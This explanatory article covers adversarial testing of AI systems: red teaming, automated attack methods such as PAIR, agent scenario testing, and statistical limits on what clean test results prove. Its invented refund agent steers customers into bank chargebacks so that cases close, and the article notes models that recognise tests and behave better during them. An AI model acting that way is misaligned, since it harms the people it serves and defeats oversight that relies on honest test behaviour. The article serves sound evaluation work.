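# Can adversarial testing of AI systems find rare failures that nobody rehearsed?

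## What a rare, unrehearsed failure is and how testers look for one

In adversarial evaluation, people or programs deliberately look for inputs or situations that make an AI system fail. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and on AI agents, which connect such a model to tools so that it can do things like send an email, change a file or move money. Adversarial testers suspect that something is wrong with the system and search for it, whereas an ordinary benchmark measures how well the system does on a fixed set of typical tasks.

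The best-known form of adversarial testing is red teaming, in which people or programs play an attacker or a difficult user. The name comes from military war games, where a red team thought like the enemy to expose weak points in a plan. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from there to cybersecurity, where red teams simulate break-ins, and then to AI, where the European Union's AI Act now includes it. People use the term loosely, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automated methods in particular blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking.

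Testers will quickly find a failure that happens one time in ten. It is harder to find failures so rare, or so dependent on unusual circumstances, that they first appear when a great many people use the system for real. The mix of inputs and situations in real use is called the system's deployment distribution, and the worst cases tend to lie in its tail, the rare and extreme end.

### The main forms of adversarial evaluation

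The simplest form of adversarial testing uses a fixed set of hostile prompts. Someone writes or collects several hundred requests that a model should refuse, testers send each one to the model, and a person or another model marks the answers. AdvBench, a set from 2023, contains 500 prompts. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that produce the unwanted behaviour. Because the prompts stay the same, two developers can run the same set and compare scores. However, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) caution in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that a model's answers vary between sessions, and so does its score. The drawback is that someone has to choose the prompts. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues stress that these sets reflect their makers' assumptions about what counts as harm, and that most are in English.

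Human red teamers can adapt when a model refuses, by rephrasing the request or by changing the subject and returning to it later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names this adaptability as a key advantage over benchmarks. What red teamers find also depends heavily on the organisers' instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to one named risk area with its own list of subcategories, and the time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. The paper argues that the range of risks an exercise covers is a design decision, because the instructions limit which harms can surface at all.

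In automated red teaming, a second language model plays the attacker. In a method called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, a judge model scores the answer, and the attacker model repeatedly revises the prompt based on the score. Automation makes thousands of attempts practical, but a person still chooses the attacker model's goal and defines what the judge model should score as a success. One practitioner in the interview study *Organization Matters* (2025) said that experts from many fields have to supply the first examples and principles before such a tool can work in a field that is new to it.

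The tests described so far show how a model answers. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming has mostly focused on flaws in single models and overlooked problems that arise between models, users and their surroundings. This gap is serious for agents because they need something to act on. Their testers therefore stage scenarios, each with a specified starting situation and course of events, and watch what the system does. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, give the example of a payment agent that might complete a standard transfer but should pause and seek approval when the amount exceeds its authority.

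Scenarios are fiddly to write. *SpecOps* (2026), which describes a program that generates them, breaks a test case into an environment, a prompt for the agent and the behaviour the tester expects, and the parts have to fit together. In its running example the first draft of a test told the agent to answer an email with third-quarter projections, and the environment contained no such projections. (A second program, whose job is to review drafts, caught it.)

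Simulation extends the scenario by adding a working imitation of the system's surroundings, such as a mock payment service and mock customers who reply. Testers can let events run for hundreds of steps, and they can break a component or an input on purpose to see how the system responds, which engineers call fault injection. They don't have to write every scenario by hand. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to derive scenarios from a structured description of an industry's regulations and performance measures. How much a simulation can reveal depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the real system and its surroundings. Hsu and colleagues want each test result to include a statement of the simulation's fidelity, including response times, access permissions and failure conditions.

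### Three ways to miss a failure

If testers do all this and observe no failure, they have a null result. The International AI Safety Report warns against reading a null result as evidence of low risk, since flaws often escape detection, particularly when a red team has little access or few resources. A failure can go undetected for different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies. An invented example helps distinguish them.

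An online shop uses an AI agent to process refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the ledger (the shop's record of payments) for an earlier refund, and instructs a payment service to send the money. It can also email customers and hand a case to a member of staff. It must never refund the same order twice. One afternoon the shop has a partial outage, with some of its systems down or slow.

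The failure may be of a known type but too infrequent to appear in the tests. Suppose the payment service sends a customer's money, but the confirmation goes missing on its way back to the agent. The testers foresaw this and simulated a missing confirmation 200 times. Each time, the agent looked in the ledger, found the refund and closed the case. But a language model's behavior is partly random, and one time in 5,000 this agent skips the ledger and sends the money again. The testers' 200 runs will very probably contain no such case. If 20,000 confirmations go missing over a year of real use, the shop pays about four customers twice. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, gives the example of a cable that is unlikely enough to snap that it never does in testing, but likely enough that one eventually does after many cars are sold. Running the same test more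 times would help, and the number of runs needed can be calculated.

Repeating the same tests won't find a failure that depends on a combination or order of conditions the testers never tried, even if they know each condition separately. Hsu and colleagues recommend that testers cover conditions including tool and network failures, outdated data, and delayed handoffs to people. Suppose the shop's testers try these one at a time and the agent handles each. Then the payment service has an outage, and the confirmation of a refund goes missing. The agent checks the ledger, as it should, but the ledger is running twenty minutes late and shows no refund. The agent hands the case to a member of staff, who has ninety others waiting. The customer hears nothing and writes again, which opens a new case with no link to the old one. The ledger still shows no refund and the payment service has recovered,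 so the agent sends the money a second time.

None of the agent's steps was a mistake, given the information it had, so engineers have to look at the whole chain to see the harm. This is a failure sequence, a chain of events that leads to harm although each event alone might not. The order of events matters, because the shop would have paid only once if the ledger had caught up before the customer wrote again. Chance has little to do with it. Testers never staged this chain, but if they had staged it a hundred times, they might well have seen a hundred double refunds.

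Testers may also fail to imagine the type of failure or its cause. The shop's testers thought of a bad refund as one that was too large, went to the wrong person, or was paid twice. Now the outage continues, the payment service rejects every instruction, and cases pile up. The agent, which has been instructed to resolve each case, begins emailing customers that the quickest way to get their money back is to dispute the charge with their bank. The customers do so, the banks return the money, and the cases close. After several hundred disputes in a day, the company that handles the shop's card payments suspends the shop's account. Every check on refunds still passes, because the agent made no wrong refund. Even if one of these emails had appeared in a test, the testers would have marked that run as a pass.

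Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, makes a related distinction in engineering between perfect storms, which are rare combinations of familiar events, and black swans, which people cannot imagine because they have known nothing like them. She thinks true black swans are extremely rare, and that industry and government use them as an excuse for poor planning. According to *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), an account of her work, the designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant ignored two earthquakes, in 869 and 1611, that had raised waves similar to those of March 2011. The emails about banks are somewhat similar, because anyone who had worked in card payments could have warned the testers about disputed charges. Whether testers can imagine a failure therefore depends partly on whom they consult.

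The example also shows the difference between "rare" and "unrehearsed". A condition is unrehearsed if it was in neither the tests nor the training of the system (or of a human operator). The testers had rehearsed the missing confirmation, and the failure they missed there was rare. They had not rehearsed a missing confirmation combined with a late ledger, a slow handoff and an impatient customer, although each part was familiar to them. Once that combination occurred, the failure was close to certain.

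### Coverage of what?

Coverage is the share of relevant conditions, or of possible failures, that a set of tests reaches. A coverage figure means little unless testers say what it is a share of. For the refund agent, input coverage concerns the messages and orders that customers might send. Condition coverage concerns the state of everything around the agent, such as a late ledger or a payment service that is down. Sequence coverage concerns the order in which those conditions and the agent's own actions can occur. Failure-type coverage concerns the kinds of harm that the tests could produce and that somebody would recognise.

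A test set can cover one of these well and another poorly. If the testers send the agent 10,000 messages, polite and furious, in thirty languages, while every service runs normally, they cover inputs well but don't cover the outage. If they send one bland message under each of eight faults in turn, they cover every condition on their list but hardly any inputs. They also cover no sequences of faults, though eight faults make 56 ordered pairs and 336 ordered triples. Replaying last year's outage minute by minute gives them one long, realistic sequence, but if they check only for double refunds, they will miss the emails about banks. An accountant who reads twenty ordinary transcripts and flags anything odd adds almost no coverage of inputs or conditions, but may add a lot of coverage of failure types.

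Even a single kind of coverage can flatter a test set. *AgentAssay* (2026), which deals with retesting agents after a change, splits coverage into five separate numbers. The simplest is tool coverage:

tool coverage = number of tools the tests invoked ÷ number of tools available

An agent with ten tools, of which the tests use three, scores 0.30 on tool coverage. A tool that the agent calls once with a trivial input counts as much as one tested with many different inputs, so the refund agent could score 1.0 after one morning of easy requests. *AgentAssay* therefore measures the variety of inputs separately. Coverage of failure types is even harder to calculate, because nobody has a complete list of possible failures and so the total to divide by is unknown.

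Software testers have long had ways to limit the number of tests they need. They pick one example to stand for a whole class of inputs (a $40 refund for all small refunds), concentrate tests around the edges of a class, and try combinations of a small number of settings. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that these methods are harder to apply to agents because they assume testers can define the relevant inputs, states and actions well enough to sample them, and can judge behaviour from a single output or change of state. In the double refund, no single output was wrong on its own. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that agent testing does not yet have a widely accepted standard for when a set of tests is enough, and that practitioners decide project by project.

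### Why human operators are a useful comparison

Airlines and power companies have faced this problem for decades. Engines seldom fail on take-off and reactors seldom lose their coolant, so crews cannot learn to handle such events on the job. Instead, they practise in simulators, where an instructor stages a fault and watches how they respond. This practice has the same gaps as AI testing. A crew may have drilled two faults separately but never together, or may meet a fault that no instructor thought of. But real emergencies occasionally happen and investigators write them up, so there is a record of how crews fared in conditions their simulators had left out. One limit of the comparison is that a crew learns from a simulator session, while a test by itself only measures how an AI system behaves.

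Researchers who study human operators draw similar distinctions. SSM's *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (2017), a report from the Swedish nuclear regulator, presents three categories from the researcher Westrum. Regular threats occur often enough for operators to have a standard response. Irregular threats are individually unlikely but so numerous that nobody can prepare for all of them. Unexampled events are outside the responders' collective experience. In aviation, Shawn Pruchnicki of Ohio State University, in an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, uses "robustness" only for meeting challenges with the methods and resources that training provided, and "resilience" for what crews show when no checklist fits.

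"Unknown faults cannot be simulated", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She added that even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave if nobody has ever experienced it. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so the operator has to fill in the rest. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. She concluded that training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Simulators can still help with this, because an improbable event that the trainer knows about can be new to the trainee.

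## What a clean test result can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time testers run it, and no run influences another. The system gets through one run with probability 1 − p and through two runs with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). For n runs:

chance of seeing no failure = (1 − p)^n

The refund agent skipped the ledger one time in 5,000, and its testers staged the missing confirmation 200 times, so they had a 96% chance of seeing no failures. A much larger test can still be likely to miss a rare failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight widely used test sets for language models, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. If a model fails once in 10,000 prompts, a test of that size has about an 81% chance of finding no failures. If people then use the model ten million times, it will fail about 1,000 times.

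Testers don't know p, so they use the formula in reverse and ask which failure rates a clean result makes implausible. By convention they rule out any rate at which a clean result would turn up less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. So:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

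Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 2,100 runs can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than about once in 700 runs. That still allows for about 14,000 failures in ten million uses. They would need thirty million clean runs, three for every use, to lower the limit to one expected failure in ten million uses.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. It isn't the chance that this particular system is that safe, which also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. With few runs, testers can solve the equation exactly instead of using the rule of three. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) does so for an automated evaluation tool that raised no false alarms on 20 components. The exact limit on its false-alarm rate is 13.9%, compared with 15% from the rule of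 three. According to the paper, this limit doesn't apply to kinds of component that the test left out.

Nobody can do this calculation from a percentage alone. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported "0%", without a number of trials or a rounding convention, may not mean zero failures. The counts that developers do publish can refer to different things. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, whereas an Anthropic figure counted tasks, with thirty attempts allowed at each. Neither count can simply be used as n.

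The rule also covers only the failures the judge detects. If the judge detects half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. If it detects none, as with the refund agent's emails about banks, a clean result sets no limit.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift someone's opinion of a model. She compares two hypotheses: the model fails at some worrying rate p, or it fails at half that rate, which would be acceptable. Each hypothesis gives the clean result a certain probability, and dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

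likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]^n

A clean result should multiply the odds that the model is the worrying one by the chance that the worrying model gives a clean result, divided by the chance that the acceptable model does. With 520 prompts and a worrying failure rate of 1 in 1,000, those chances are 59% and 77%, so the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began at even odds should still think it 44% likely that the model is the worrying one.

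Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which any single result could move the odds, given the size of the test. For a fixed set of prompts, a clean result is the best possible news, so its likelihood ratio sets the ceiling on reassurance. Rescoring or reformatting the same results cannot raise it. The ratio gets closer to 1, which is no evidence at all, as the failure in question gets rarer. Kaur calculates how many clean, independent runs testers need:

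| What the testers want from a clean result | Failure rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is the worrying one | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Let a model with this failure rate pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

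A set of 2,100 prompts is big enough for everything in the first column. It can only halve the odds for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and it cannot halve them for a rate of 1 in 10,000. If testers can do at most 100,000 runs, they cannot halve the odds for any failure rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger test sets in such cases and rely on other kinds of evidence.

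Her paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. She calls the mathematics elementary and traces it to a 1983 medical statistics paper, and anyone can check the table with a calculator. She assumed the failure rates at the top of the table and doesn't claim to have measured them in any model. She also chose to compare the worrying rate with half that rate. If testers instead compare the worrying model with one that never fails, they need about half as many runs to shift the odds by the same factor.

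Kaur writes that when the worrying rate is 1 in 100, a clean set of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This is easy to misread, because at that rate both results favour the acceptable model. The worrying model should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the acceptable one between two and three times, so a single failure is closer to what the acceptable model would produce. A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the worrying rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. Below that range, a single failure is the stronger evidence. A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the model is capable of it, which a clean result can't rule out.

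### When the testers adapt

A skilled red teamer can adapt to the model's replies, so they may find failures in an afternoon that 100,000 fixed prompts would miss. If so, testers need fewer trials than the table shows.

Kaur replies that the same formula works for skilled attackers if testers replace the failure rate with the chance that a whole attack procedure succeeds, measured for both unsafe models and acceptably safe ones. Suppose a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. At a worrying failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds by the same factor.

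If a testing campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones, a clean result cuts the odds that a new model is unsafe by only a third. Even five clean results in a row are weaker evidence than one from a campaign that breaks unsafe models just as often but rarely breaks safe ones. Attack success rates don't show which kind of campaign was run.

An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her method in their own favour by counting each message as a trial.

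Kaur's percentages for these campaigns are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. To learn how often a campaign breaks unsafe models, testers have to try it on a reference model that they know has the flaw. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the rate. Even a published rate would overstate how well the campaign works on a new model that recognises tests and behaves better during them. A campaign that fails to break a model can be strong evidence that a known kind of flaw is absent, but testers can only guess how well it would have found a kind nobody has imagined, because they can't build a reference model with a flaw they haven't thought of. Kaur says the main open question for her results is how well adaptive search finds rare failures.

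### Similar prompts and different conditions

The table assumes independent runs, and few test sets provide them. Their makers often write a template and produce variants of it, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the others. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 2,100 prompts come in families of 25 and ρ is only 0.1, the testers learn about as much as they would from 618 independent prompts. If ρ is 1, they learn only as much as they would from 84, one per family. The formula is an approximation, but Kaur notes that clustering always makes a clean result more likely at a given failure rate.

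In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported sampling five answers to each of 328 prompts and finding that four prompts had drawn something more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual answers, though, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. It did report that about half the sampled answers to one of the four prompts were harmful, so answers to the same prompt were clearly related.

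Even if the prompts are independent, a clean result limits the failure rate only under the conditions tested. If the refund agent handles 10,000 varied messages without a failure while every service runs normally, the rule of three limits its failure rate on normal days to about 3 in 10,000, but it gives no limit for an outage. Kaur proves more generally that however low the failure rate is on the test distribution, it can be close to 100% on the deployment distribution, because the situations that cause failure may be common in use and almost absent from the tests.

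To apply a test result to real use, testers must assume something about how the two distributions are related. They might assume, for example, that no situation is more than c times as common in use as in the tests. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the rate in testing. With c = 10, a clean run of 2,100 prompts limits the failure rate to 0.14% in testing and 1.4% in use. But an unrehearsed condition never occurs in the tests, so no value of c is large enough to cover it.

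Kaur also compared two public sets of hostile prompts with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. On a scale of textual similarity, the hostile prompts scored 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real queries, so the sets don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as their makers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. Conventional software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observed that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

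### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Testers can't count the types of failure they have missed, but they can estimate how often those types will turn up. The method comes from Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. It uses the types that testers have seen exactly once:

chance that the next run shows a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of runs

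Suppose the testers run the refund agent on 2,000 randomly drawn cases and sort its failures into types. Some types recur, and 12 appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new type is 12 ÷ 2,000, or 0.6%, so the testers should expect to wait about 167 runs for one. The estimate works because the next run is in much the same position as any run already in the record. If the testers compared each run with the other 1,999, exactly 12 runs would show a type that the others did not.

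In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the method to software testing by treating kinds of program behaviour like species an ecologist hopes to discover. This makes it useful even when testers have seen no failure. If they sort 2,000 clean runs by the order in which the agent used its tools and find 40 orders that occurred only once, about 2% of future runs should show an order they have never seen. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats such a figure as an upper bound on the chance that the next run exposes an error. That bound holds only if an error would show up as a new kind of behaviour. The double refund wouldn't, because the second time the agent checked the ledger and sent the money, as it does for an ordinary refund.

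*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to conditions that appear in a test set, but too few times to support a judgement. Testers could use it to see how much of a system's real use falls under conditions they have barely tried.

The 0.6% estimate covers all the unseen types together. It could come from one fairly common failure or from hundreds of extremely rare ones, and it doesn't measure how harmful they are. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for such estimates that holds for any distribution, but with 2,000 runs and 95% confidence its margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Böhme reports that the method usually performs nearly as well as any estimator could, but a developer who wants a guarantee can claim only that the true figure is below about 12%.

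Good-Turing requires random draws from a fixed distribution. Adaptive search doesn't provide them, so the estimate depends on the attacker's habits. An attacker who finds a new weakness will usually try variations on it. Once that type has twenty examples instead of one, the estimate falls, although the attacker has learned nothing about other weaknesses. If the attacker instead moves on after finding each weakness once, more types stay at a count of one and the estimate rises. Even with random draws, testers can spoil the estimate by watching it and stopping when it looks good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a version that remains valid when testers make decisions during testing.

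### The limits on proving very high reliability

Engineers met these problems decades ago, when they began using software to control aircraft and reactors. Some of these systems had to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test that requirement. A system that just meets it fails about once every ten billion hours on average. Testers would wait 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

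Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli of NASA took data from an experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because early testing finds the bugs that often cause failures. The remaining bugs rarely cause failures, so removing each one improves the program less. In tests of one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

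They also asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a long run without failures. After t₀ hours of perfect operation:

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. Strong prior beliefs would reduce the testing needed, but engineers who need an even chance of a million hours and will test for only a thousand essentially have to believe the system is that reliable before they start. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible grounds for such a belief, including simple designs, small changes to trusted products and good development methods. They concluded that for complex software these add some confidence, but far less than the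 strictest requirements demand.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the same calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. If the fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, it would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer, which would take about 500 years. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that the fleet's crash rate is no higher than the reported human rate. The same hundred cars could drive that far in a month.

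These calculations ignore everything people know about a car except its mileage. In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a co-author of a later reanalysis objected that any company developing a car would take many precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the company's existing confidence. The reanalysis still found strong claims hard to prove, and its results depended heavily on that earlier confidence.

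The years and centuries don't apply directly to AI agents, because a simulated refund takes much less time than a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could test a system to the one-in-a-billion standard in 16 days if it receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to try. Looking back on their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made enormous simulated tests possible, but thought the main doubt would then be whether the simulation and the program that marks the results could be trusted. They also rejected the idea, common among their readers, that they had set a universal limit such as 1 in 10,000. How much testers can prove depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect.

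### Common causes

Engineers can reduce the amount of testing needed by building several safeguards, testing each one to a modest standard, and multiplying their failure probabilities, but only if the safeguards fail independently. In that case, two safeguards that each fail one time in 1,000 would both fail one time in a million.

That multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A common cause, a single condition that makes several things fail together, can make the answer wrong by many orders of magnitude. The double refund in the online shop required a missing confirmation, a late ledger and a slow handoff to staff. If each occurred independently a thousandth of the time, all three would coincide a billionth of the time. But if the same outages cause all three and total nine hours a year, the three coincide about a thousandth of the time, which is about a million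 times as often.

Butler and Finelli examined this problem in systems where three teams write separate programs for the same task and a majority vote decides the output. Suppose each program fails on one input in a million, and the system receives one input per second. If the programs fail independently, the chance that two of them fail together during an hour is about one in 90 million. Without that assumption, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

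Experiments have contradicted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In the best known, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence predicted. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this can happen even if the teams never influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Multiplying those rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million, but both programs fail on one input in 10,000.

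Testers can easily miss a shared weakness that makes programs fail together. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, two programs each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but a shared weakness makes this happen once every ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for a hundred years would still have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure, and might take this as evidence that the failures are independent.

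*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes how much testers can claim from testing safeguards separately, without assuming that they fail independently. Suppose a system fails only when two safeguards fail together, and each has passed 1,500 tests. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 500 on each safeguard's failure rate. If the safeguards failed independently, testers could multiply these bounds to get 1 in 250,000 for the system. Without that assumption, they can claim only 1 in 1,000, the same as if they had tested the whole system 3,000 times. To justify the smaller number, they need evidence about how the safeguards fail together, which separate tests cannot provide.

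## Experiments that estimate rare failures from small samples

By the rule of three, testers need 30,000 runs without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000. That figure assumes they record only whether each run failed. They may need far fewer runs if they also measure how close each input came to causing a failure and extrapolate from the closest. They can also deliberately make failures more frequent and then correct the estimate for that. Researchers have tried both methods on language models and checked some of the estimates against much larger samples.

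### The elicitation probability of an input

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It normally picks each token at random, favouring more likely tokens, so the same message can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. The elicitation probability of a message is the chance that a single sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If testers send a message 1,000 times and get three harmful answers, they estimate its elicitation probability at 0.003.

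Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much testers can miss when they take only one answer per input. They put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models, without any tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4 the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%, and for Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%.

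A program marked the answers, and with so many answers its mistakes add up. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer, even if the model never gave any.

### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

A test of 1,000 inputs may produce no failures, even though some inputs are more likely than others to cause one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the highest of these probabilities to forecast failures across up to about a thousand times as many inputs. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

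They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, whereas the score can take any value, so they can extend a straight line through the scores without ever forecasting an impossible probability. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after Gumbel, for which:

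log(share of inputs above a given score) ≈ a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They then ask which score only one input in n should exceed:

forecast score for n inputs = −(log n + b) ÷ a

Suppose the refund agent's testers write 1,000 messages to try to talk it into a refund the customer isn't owed. The worst message has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, the tenth worst has 1 in 100,000, and the eight between them lie on the same line. Then a is about −4.51 and b is about −15.62, and the score rises by 0.51 each time the number of messages grows tenfold.

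| Share of messages at least this dangerous | Score | Elicitation probability | How the testers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.44 | 1 in 100,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.42 | 1 in 63 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.91 | 1 in 12 | Forecast |

If 100,000 such messages arrive in real use, the testers should expect the most dangerous one to cause a failure about one time in twelve. If they had sent each of their 1,000 messages once, they would have had a more than 99% chance of seeing no failures.

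Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 by sampling would take hundreds of thousands of answers to a single message. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing one exact harmful sentence for each topic and multiplying the probabilities the model assigned to each token in it. The product is the chance that the model would write that sentence. The calculation is quick, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information.

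For their main experiment, the researchers had a version of Claude without the usual safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, all trying to obtain instructions. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries as the test and up to 90,000 others as the imagined deployment, and repeated this with many separate sets. They tested two Claude models and the base models from which those were trained. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, a method that extrapolates from typical queries instead of the worst ones.

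They forecast three quantities. Errors in the table are average orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk: the highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency: the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
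| Aggregate risk: the chance of at least one harmful answer if each query gets one answer (from tests of 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The total risk across many queries can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

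The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, yet 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of those misses may be harmless, since the chance that a model writes one exact sentence is usually tiny. The average absolute error was below two percentage points.

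A smaller experiment came closer to what developers want to know. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 17 percentage points on average. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

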